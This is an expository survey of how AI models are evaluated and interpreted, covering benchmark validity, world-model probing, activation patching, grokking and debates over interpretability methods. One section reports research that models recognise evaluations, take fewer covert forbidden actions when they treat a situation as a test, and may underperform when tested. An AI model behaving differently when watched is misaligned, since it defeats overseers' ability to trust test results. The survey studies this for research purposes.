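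Machine learning researchers began to pay close attention to strange failures after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks* in 2013. They calculated changes to photographs that were too small for people to notice but made a network give the wrong label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. Other networks often mislabelled these adversarial examples too, even networks trained on different pictures, so the cause was not peculiar to one set of weights. Ordinary test photographs could not have revealed the problem, because a network that recognises buses by their shape and one that relies on faint patterns of pixels may get the same photographs right. But researchers find adversarial examples by searching for them deliberately, so we can't infer much from them about how often the network will mislabel the photographs that people actually take.

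### Predicting errors from the training task

It is easy to make up an explanation for an error after it has happened, so a prediction made in advance is a better test. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) derived its prediction from what language models are trained to do, which is to predict the next word. If that training has shaped everything a model does, the model should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where probability is irrelevant. A model that simply followed the instructions would do equally well whether the answer was probable or not. The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, on eleven tasks. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4. Shift ciphers replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and Pig Latin is a children's word game that rearranges the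 sounds of English words.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy when probable or common | Accuracy when improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | the version of the game | 42% | 23% |
| Encode in a shift cipher | the text to encode | 21% | 11% |

Individual examples show the same tendency. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It also counted a string of 30 letters correctly but answered 30, the more common number in writing, for a string of 29.

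These results are strong evidence that GPT-4 didn't apply a rule in the same way to every input, but they don't show that it had no rule at all. A person would probably also find it easier to reverse a sensible sentence than a jumble of words, because the meaning helps them catch mistakes.

A year later McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tasks with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. It did much better overall, but its accuracy in decoding ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It formed acronyms almost perfectly whether it used the first letter of each word, which is common, or the second, which is rare. But it wrote far more text before answering in the rare version, so the amount of text a model writes can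 reveal a difficulty that no longer causes errors.

Success can be just as revealing when a hypothesis predicts failure. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine word patterns from their training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested this view by describing invented languages with very unusual rules to five models, without giving examples. Relying on familiar word patterns would often have led to a wrong answer. Each model produced 50 outputs for each rule, and for every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. The tasks were hard and many outputs were wrong, but a few exact translations are enough to refute a claim that models can never follow such rules.

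### A taxi that gets lost

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much can depend on which cases a test includes. The researchers trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. The transformers learned to predict the next turn without ever seeing a map. The researchers wanted to know whether the transformers had formed a correct map of Manhattan's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

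The obvious test is whether the predicted turn is legal, meaning that there is a street in that direction. All the networks passed it almost perfectly, but Vafa and colleagues explain why this is weak evidence. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, and they may choose any column that is not full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Telling two positions apart often requires looking many moves ahead.

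They therefore compared whole sequences of turns, using two measures. Compression measures whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Distinction measures whether, when two routes lead to different places, the network accepts the continuations that are possible after one route but not the other, and accepts them only after that route. A network with a perfect map would score 1 on both. They also forced detours on the networks by replacing some predicted turns with other legal turns.

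| Routes used in training | Compression | Distinction (share of differences found) | Valid routes without detours | With random detours at 10% of turns | With random detours at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with random changes to street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

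The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted each network's routes. Even the map for the network trained on random routes contained streets that ran in impossible directions and would have had to pass over others. To check whether the network could have the right map and just make occasional errors, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate and drew a map from those. That map looked much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

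Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the network trained on random routes and concluded instead that it has an accurate map and uses it. They averaged its activations at each intersection and checked whether these averages showed where the taxi was on new routes. For 99.6% of the intersections, the averages identified the position at least nine times out of ten. Then, in 200 trials, they replaced the activations with those of another intersection one turn from the goal. The network chose the turn that was right for the new position in 93% of the trials, compared with 8% when they used the activations of a random intersection.

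According to Beckmann and colleagues, the failures happen because the network loses track of the taxi's position on the map. Thousands of intersections share a small set of activation patterns, and the signal for the current intersection can become too weak to stand out from the others. This happens especially when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. These situations are rare in the training data but much more common in the tests, where the start and the destination were typically 32 turns apart instead of nine. The network's errors were therefore not random, which made the comparison with random errors misleading. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position throughout, the share of routes with only legal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Neither became perfect, so the weak signal may not be the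 whole explanation.

The same method reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections in the two networks trained on shortest routes, which fits with their collapse after a few detours. A trained probe that Vafa and colleagues had used still found the current intersection in more than 90% of cases, so this result depends partly on the measure. Both networks also contain a signal for the direction of the destination, as does the network trained on random routes. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the signal from the random-route network, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. This is close to a double dissociation, because either the map or the sense of direction can be impaired while the other remains.

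A fairer test would keep the taxi's trips no longer than those in training, so that an error is more likely to come from the map than from difficulty in planning long trips. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes this version of the test.

### Planets without gravity

A planet's orbit can also be predicted in more than one way. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later derived these from a force between the sun and the planet, proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits accurately has learned anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a measure where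 1 is perfect.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further on new data) for a different task, outputting the force on each planet. A network that already represented the forces should need very little extra training for this. The fine-tuned network's answers were poor, and when the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended on a single mass and not on distance. As a check, they did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search returned Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb that work for particular tasks.

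Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the trouble to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with some noise added, and varied how many earlier positions the network could see. With 100 positions, trained probes could read the measurements of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, the probes could read the force better than the measurements of the ellipse.

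Networks that saw many past positions therefore failed to learn Newton's law partly because Kepler's method was available and worked better. The networks that saw 100 positions also made more accurate long-range predictions. The failure on forces is good evidence that the original network did not use Newton's law in the new task, but it does not show what the network used instead. Liu and colleagues trained different networks in a simpler setting, so the ellipses they found do not show this either.

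### Failing a test and lacking an ability

The calculation for the addition network gave memorised patterns a probability of 0.94 because it included only two explanations. Suppose the developers add a third, that the network follows the carrying rule but misreads the columns because of how they typed the sum. If misreading would also make the network fail with probability 0.8, and all three explanations are equally likely beforehand, then after one failure the probability of memorised patterns is only 0.48, the same as that of misreading.

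Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, roughly what a speaker can do, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion, which also depends on things like tiredness and distraction. The distinction is useful for models because their results can change a great deal with the test conditions. When Sato worded the same multiplication task in five ways, one Qwen2.5 model made no errors on numbers up to 26 with the worst wording and up to 43 with the best.

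For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) took 80 problems that the best models solve without a mistake in Python, a very common programming language, and asked for solutions in languages that hardly anyone uses. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which mostly move a pointer along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. GPT-5.4 was given the language's documentation and one attempt at each problem, and it solved 2 of the 80.

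Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then let GPT-5.4 edit files, run its programs any number of times and submit up to three solutions to each problem. It solved 79 of the 80. The researchers saw in the logs that the strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck program. When they forbade this, GPT-5.4 solved 29. It was right to infer from the 2 correct solutions that the model could not solve such problems in Brainfuck in one attempt without running anything, but it would have been wrong to infer that it could not solve them at all.

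The researchers also varied the help the weaker models received, which is a good way to find out why a model fails. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems with or without a written description of the strategy. It solved 64 when given a small library of ready-made Python parts that contained no solutions. The smaller Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library. So Sonnet seems to have lacked mainly the parts, while Haiku could not put them together even when it had them.

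Models can fail at a task even when they are given the rule for it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) tested models on adding numbers of 5 to 35 digits. In one condition, the researchers gave the models the carrying rule and asked for every step, but accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. One model got the carry right in 49.4% of steps, about as often as it would have by always writing the same digit. These results make it unlikely that the models failed only because they had not thought of the rule.

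Many of the older failures have become weaker or appear only when the model is denied tools, but some were still present in 2026. In Sato's results from January, GPT-5.2 misjudged whether the number of ones in 11000 is odd or even, and it often got a string of eleven brackets wrong even in its reasoning mode. Later models may well pass the same tests.

### When a model recognises the test

A good result can also mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; people scored 0.92. Schoen and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), found that OpenAI's models took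 fewer forbidden covert actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test, and presented evidence that the link is causal. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

If a model that always behaves well and a model that behaves well only in tests would both pass, developers can't use a pass to tell which one they have, however often they repeat the test. Bad behaviour in a test still shows how the model can behave. A poor score on a test of skill is harder to interpret, because a model that recognises the test might also do worse than it could.

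### From a score to a claim about ability

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what people must assume when they draw conclusions from a benchmark, a standard test with fixed questions and a fixed way of scoring. They borrow from validity theory, which psychologists developed for tests of intelligence and school achievement. On this approach, it makes little sense to ask whether a test is valid in itself, because validity belongs to a particular conclusion that somebody draws from the scores. The measurement M supports the conclusion I only together with assumptions A:

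M and A → I.

The most modest conclusion is about how the model will do on more questions of the same kind. If ℓ measures how far the model's output f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ, the average error on n test questions is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

A model's error rate on a test is a good estimate of its error rate on new questions under three conditions. The test questions must be independent of the model, so the developers must not have trained on them. They must also be drawn independently from the same source as the new questions, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but they require a larger test.

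The conditions support the claim that the addition network will get about 91% of random three-digit sums right, but not the claim that it can add. That claim also requires the assumption that a network without the general rule would have done worse on this test, and the memorised patterns show that this assumption is false. Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point about ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers have often treated progress on ImageNet as progress in recognising images generally, which requires further assumptions about how it relates to other collections and about what "recognising images" means.

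Claims about what a model cannot do also need assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all their models did badly. Some concluded that such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that one must first rule out that the sample was too small or the data left out something important.

They recommend stating the intended conclusion, listing the conditions it depends on, collecting evidence for and against each one, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. In the taxi study, for example, the claim that the network trained on random routes had no accurate map depended on the condition that a network with such a map would have passed the tests. Beckmann and colleagues found that this condition did not hold. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that the network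 cannot be relied on to keep track of its position on long and unusual trips. That claim may be more useful to a taxi passenger.

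## What do experiments inside a network add, and when do they amount to a mechanism?

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas replaced the taxi network's activations with those from another intersection to test what the network would do if one of its parts behaved differently, which no choice of input can show. A mechanistic explanation needs many such results, and it must also describe what each part does and how the parts work together.

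### Ablation, patching, interchange and steering

Most of these experiments use transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called a state, for each word of a text, and every layer adds to these states. Attention heads add information from earlier words, and blocks of neurons add the results of calculations on the word's own state. From the last word's final state, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every word that could come next. A higher logit makes a word more probable.

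Ablation removes the contribution of one part of a network. For example, researchers run the network on a text, replace the output of one attention head with zeros, let the rest of the network run, and measure how much worse the answer gets. Zero has no special meaning inside a network, so some researchers use the head's average output instead (mean ablation) or its output on a different text (resample ablation). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why ablation is imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also carry the information that the text is in English and that it states a fact about a place. Ablation can remove all of this at once, so a worse answer doesn't show which piece of information mattered.

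Activation patching is more selective. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), it takes two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" and note the answer.
3. Run it on "The Colosseum is in" again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one.

If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried information about the landmark. Researchers then repeat the third run for other layers and words. The difference between the two prompts determines what they can find. If they take the saved activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", they will find the parts that respond to the language and miss any part that responds the same way to both prompts.

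Suppose we measure the output by subtracting the logit of "Rome" from the logit of "Paris", with invented numbers. The measure is 3 on the Eiffel Tower prompt, which researchers call the clean run, and −1 on the Colosseum prompt, the corrupted run. After patching it is 2. The patch therefore restores

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

of the effect. A score like this needs checking against the separate logits. A patch that merely damaged the network, so that it no longer preferred either city, would move the measure from −1 to 0 and earn a score of 25% without carrying any information about the Eiffel Tower.

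Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions answer different questions. Copying a clean part tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying a corrupted part tests whether the clean one is necessary. The results can differ completely when two parts, A and B, work together:

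| How the behaviour depends on A and B | Copy only A from the clean run into the corrupted run | Copy only A from the corrupted run into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect | The behaviour breaks |
| Either one is enough | The behaviour returns | No effect |

The scores of different parts also don't have to add up to 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Patching the neuron alone restores the answer completely, because its saved value already reflects the information the head copied.

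Many researchers use "interchange intervention" as another name for patching, especially when they test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose the developers of the addition network think they have found the part that stores the carry from the ones column. They run the network on 352 + 415, where the ones column produces no carry, and on 128 + 234, where it produces a carry of 1. Then they run 352 + 415 again, with the suspected part's values copied from the run on 128 + 234. If they are right, the network should now answer 777 instead of 767. That answer would be persuasive evidence because it is correct for neither sum. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

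Steering adds something to a state instead of copying part of another one. If h is the state and v is a direction, the new state is

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the average state on one kind of text, such as negative film reviews, from the average on another, such as positive ones. If adding v makes the model write more positively, they have found a way to control it. They have learned less about how it normally produces positive text, since with a large α the new state may be unlike any that a real text would produce.

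### What philosophers require of a mechanism

The philosophers William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, whom Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite, define a mechanism by its parts, their operations and their organisation. A successful patch identifies at most one part.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Carl Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to a mechanism, which he called mutual manipulability. Changing the part must change what the whole does, and changing what the whole does must change what the part does. Certain cells in a mouse's hippocampus pass, because the mouse gets lost when researchers block them, and the cells become active when the mouse runs through a maze. The power supply of a computer running a language model meets only the first condition. Unplugging it stops the answers, but changing the question barely changes how the power supply works.

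Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the second half of the test does not involve an intervention in Woodward's sense. The cells' activity is part of the mouse's navigating, so nobody can change the navigating separately and then see whether the cells' activity changes. With a network, the second half amounts to changing the input and recording the part's activation, which is easy but shows only that the part responds to the task.

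Bechtel describes the search for mechanisms as looking down, around and up. Looking down means finding the parts and their operations, and looking around means finding how they are organised. Looking up means studying the whole system's surroundings, because these affect what the mechanism does. For a network, the surroundings include the inputs it receives. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patching result holds only for the kinds of prompt the researchers used, so studying a network's parts cannot replace studying how its inputs affect it.

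### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) came unusually close to a complete mechanistic explanation in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

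Its method is to turn numbers into angles. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The attention heads and neurons combine the two inputs by the rule

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching rule for the sine. The output weights then give each possible answer c a score proportional to

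cos(w(a + b − c)).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer scores highest. With one frequency the margin would be tiny, because the best wrong answers would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. A wrong answer that comes close at one frequency does worse at others, so adding the scores widens the right answer's lead.

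Nanda and colleagues supported this account with observations and interventions. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, reproduced the weights between the neurons and the logits with an error of less than 0.55%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the values given by the formulas, the accuracy did not change and the loss rose by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly raised the loss. Keeping only these five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts of the logits that the account leaves out did not help the network.

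The explanation also revealed a change that did not show in the network's test results. The network first memorised its training sums, kept failing at new ones for thousands of passes through the data, and then suddenly improved, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at each stage with only the five frequencies and how well without them. Both measures began to change after about 1,400 passes, but results on new sums did not improve sharply until about 9,400. Between those points, the network was gradually building up the circular method.

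All this took a lot of manual work on one small network with one task. Even closely related tasks are harder to analyse. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other operations in modular arithmetic have no analytical algorithm for researchers to look for. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes even modular addition in transformers as not yet fully understood, particularly in theory.

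Accounts of larger models are much less complete. A well-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a text in which Mary and John go to a store, ending with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to a circuit, a small set of connected parts responsible for a behaviour. Some of the circuit's attention heads signal where the repeated name is. Others, the name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The circuit explains one behaviour of one small model, and researchers were still using it as a test case in late 2026. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka concluded in 2025 that most research addresses only parts of the goal of reverse-engineering a network.

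### What each kind of evidence supports

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish several claims that researchers easily confuse. The modular addition network illustrates all of them:

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Example from modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Researchers can read it from the activations | The activations contain sines and cosines of the angles |
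| The network uses the information | Removing it changes later states or the output | Removing one of the five frequencies raises the loss |
| A part is causally relevant | Changing the part changes the behaviour | Without the ten directions that the output weights read from the neurons, the network does worse than guessing |
| The part has a particular role | The effects match a specific operation and not its rivals | Formulas for adding angles can replace 433 neurons |
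| The parts have a particular organisation | Researchers know which parts depend on which | The neurons combine the two angles, and the output weights compare the result with each answer |

A system can contain information that it doesn't use. Hu and colleagues cite a study of human vision in which researchers could read an object's category, such as whether it was an animal, from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predicted how people categorised the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. A trained probe can therefore show that information is available, but only an intervention can show that the network relies on it.

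Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference between causal relevance and role with an example from zebra finches. When researchers suddenly silence a region of the bird's brain, its song breaks down at once. But when they destroy the same region permanently, the song deteriorates and then recovers, so the region can't be indispensable for singing. Hu and colleagues explain that suddenly silencing it also disrupts the circuits that receive its signals. Someone who had done only the first experiment would have known that the region was causally relevant, but could easily have been wrong about its role.

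Finding out how a network's parts are organised often requires experiments on several of them at once. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of a region at the front of its brain predicts which movement it will make. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the earlier pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Apparently either half can preserve the plan and restore it in the other, which an experiment on one half alone could not have shown.

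Patching one part at a time has the same weakness, as Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*. Suppose head A sends its output to head B. Patching A lets B respond as usual, and patching B leaves A unchanged. Neither experiment shows what happens when A changes and B doesn't respond as usual. Two explanations can therefore predict the same results for all patches of one part but different results for a combination. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and the larger Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues used the connection between two parts to calculate which interaction single patches would probably miss. In 171 of those runs, that interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched both parts.

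Even when two parts of a network could interact, the effect may be small in practice. In the circuit for Mary and John, Kadu and colleagues changed a head that signals the repeated name and measured how much a name mover's effect changed. In the median run, it changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They regard this result as exploratory, but it suggests that researchers can reuse some measurements of single heads when describing a whole circuit.

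### When other parts compensate

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant, because later parts may make up for the loss. When Wang and colleagues ablated a name mover in GPT-2 small, a backup head took over much of the copying. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this compensation, called self-repair, in several models on ordinary text. They calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the correct next word. If the direct effect is 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2 after ablation, the self-repair is 0.3.

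Some of this repair needs no backup head. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final state by a measure of its overall size, a step known as LayerNorm. Removing a head's output usually makes the state smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and everything else counts for more. If S is the size before ablation and S′ the size afterwards, then for a head in the last layer

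change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% difference in the size of the state offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this step accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

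They also found that self-repair is usually incomplete and varies a lot from one word to the next. For some words, ablating a helpful head even improved the prediction. Ablation will therefore often show that a head matters, but the size of the drop in performance is a poor measure of how much. In the finches, silencing the region led to the opposite mistake, making it look more important for singing than it was. Comparing a head's direct effect with the result of ablating it can reveal compensation, and so can ablating the head together with its likely backups.

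### States that no input produces

An intervention may also put a network into a state that no input would produce, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching to ablation partly because saved activations from a real prompt tend to keep the network closer to its usual states. But a patched run still combines part of one state with the rest of another, and that combination may not occur on any input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can activate hidden pathways in this way.

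The problem has led to a dispute about patching along a direction. A network often spreads a piece of information across many neurons, so researchers may want to copy only one combination of their activations, which is a direction in activation space. Distributed alignment search adjusts a direction until copying along it changes the output as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that this can create a pathway instead of finding one that the network uses.

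They illustrate the argument with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units have values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the signal. For inputs of 1 and 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third unit's value from the state for input 5 into the state for input 1 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should.

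Now suppose we copy along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Their average is 0.5 in the first state and 2.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each and produces (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so this patch looks just as successful. But neither unit carries the input to the output in a normal run, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is silent. The patch used the variation in the first unit to switch on the second.

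Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. They measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Replacing all the activations in one block of neurons did not reduce it (−8%), but patching along one learned direction in the same block reduced it by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the block's output. They don't reject the method in general. A direction learned from the model's overall state instead of this block kept nearly all of its effect in the same check.

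In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks spread information. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of trials, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the shift still matters, because several parts of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, and three such shifts together would change the answer.

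Wu and colleagues also apply the check to the tiny network's third unit, which does carry the signal. If they remove the part of its direction that cannot affect the output and copy along the remainder, the output is only 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction fails the check too. The output is 1.8 because they use the remainder at its shortened length. Restoring it to full length gives 5, but doing the same for the suspicious direction also gives 5, so neither calculation can distinguish good directions from bad in this network.

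Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a better way to judge such results. They prove that if researchers split a state into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching along each direction add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the tiny network, patching the whole state raises the output by 4. The third unit contributes +4, the suspicious direction +4, and the direction that combines the first two units with opposite signs −4.

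The usual training objective for distributed alignment search rewards larger effects, so it tends to select directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally cancel. On film reviews, a direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz learned in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the answer three times as much as replacing the whole state. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of replacing the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. This supports Makelov and colleagues on the point that matters most for mechanisms: a large effect along a learned direction is weak evidence that the network normally uses that direction. The direction may still be useful to someone who only wants to control the output.

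### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when every intervention gives the expected result, a second explanation may predict the results equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

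The researchers tried deleting every combination of neurons and connections, and 85 of the remaining circuits still computed XOR perfectly. Each of these circuits had, on average, about 536 interpretations as logical operations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms and using interchange interventions to find where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

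XOR has only four possible inputs, so reproducing its outputs is an easy test for a circuit. The matches with the two algorithms are more worrying, because they also passed tests of what happens inside the network. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues see little reason to reject an explanation just because it has one more neuron. They acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but think anyone who expects that should explain why. Hu and colleagues give some reason for hope, citing studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes even though the parts implementing it changed.

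How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If two accounts predict the same outputs, either will do for predicting outputs. But if they place the same operation in different neurons, they may imply different results from removing one of those neurons, and further experiments could then show which account is right. If no possible experiment could distinguish them, they may only be two descriptions of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that treat different quantities as basic and make identical predictions.

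### Is the contrast with behavioural study misleading?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Researchers who ablate or patch a part usually learn what it does from the change in the model's output, which is behaviour. They also learn from behaviour what there is to explain, and it can suggest how the mechanism works. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown. In the addition network, for example, the wrong answer 703 for 356 + 447 suggested memorised patterns before anyone had looked inside, so the developers had a specific hypothesis to test there.

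This seems right as a claim about how to do research. The taxi study needed both approaches, because failures on detours revealed the problem and internal interventions then showed that a missing map didn't explain it. But two networks can give the same output for every possible input and compute it differently, as the two ways of computing XOR show. Behavioural probing could never tell them apart, whereas an internal intervention might. Behaviour can also hide changes within a single network in practice. The modular addition network's results on new sums stayed poor for thousands of passes while its method was changing.

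Williams and colleagues also doubt that every network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of these levels as real, and they choose the level that suits their question. Similarly, an account of attention heads and an account of single neurons can both be correct, which answers some worries about competing explanations. This does not settle the cases that Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. For example, choosing a level does not decide between two accounts that attribute the computation of "A or B" to different neurons.

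Someone who only wants to predict a network's outputs can ignore internal differences that never affect them. But nobody can test a language model on every input, so the practical value of a mechanism depends largely on whether it helps predict the model's outputs on untested inputs.

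## What can a proof or a theory establish that testing cannot?

Engineers who calculate how air flows through a pipe usually treat the air as a continuous substance, although it consists of separate molecules. The theory of gases tells them when they can do this. Between two collisions, a molecule travels an average distance called the mean free path, λ. If L is the width of the channel, the Knudsen number is

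Kn = λ / L.

Kn is the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, divided by the channel width. When Kn is small, a molecule collides with others many times before it crosses the channel, so the gas behaves as a continuous fluid. When Kn approaches 1, many molecules cross with hardly any collisions, and the equations for a continuous fluid stop working. The mean free path in air at ordinary pressure is about 68 nanometres, so Kn is about 0.00007 in a channel 1 millimetre wide. Engineers commonly use the continuous equations unchanged up to a Kn of 0.001. In a channel 100 nanometres wide, Kn is about 0.7, and they need a different method.

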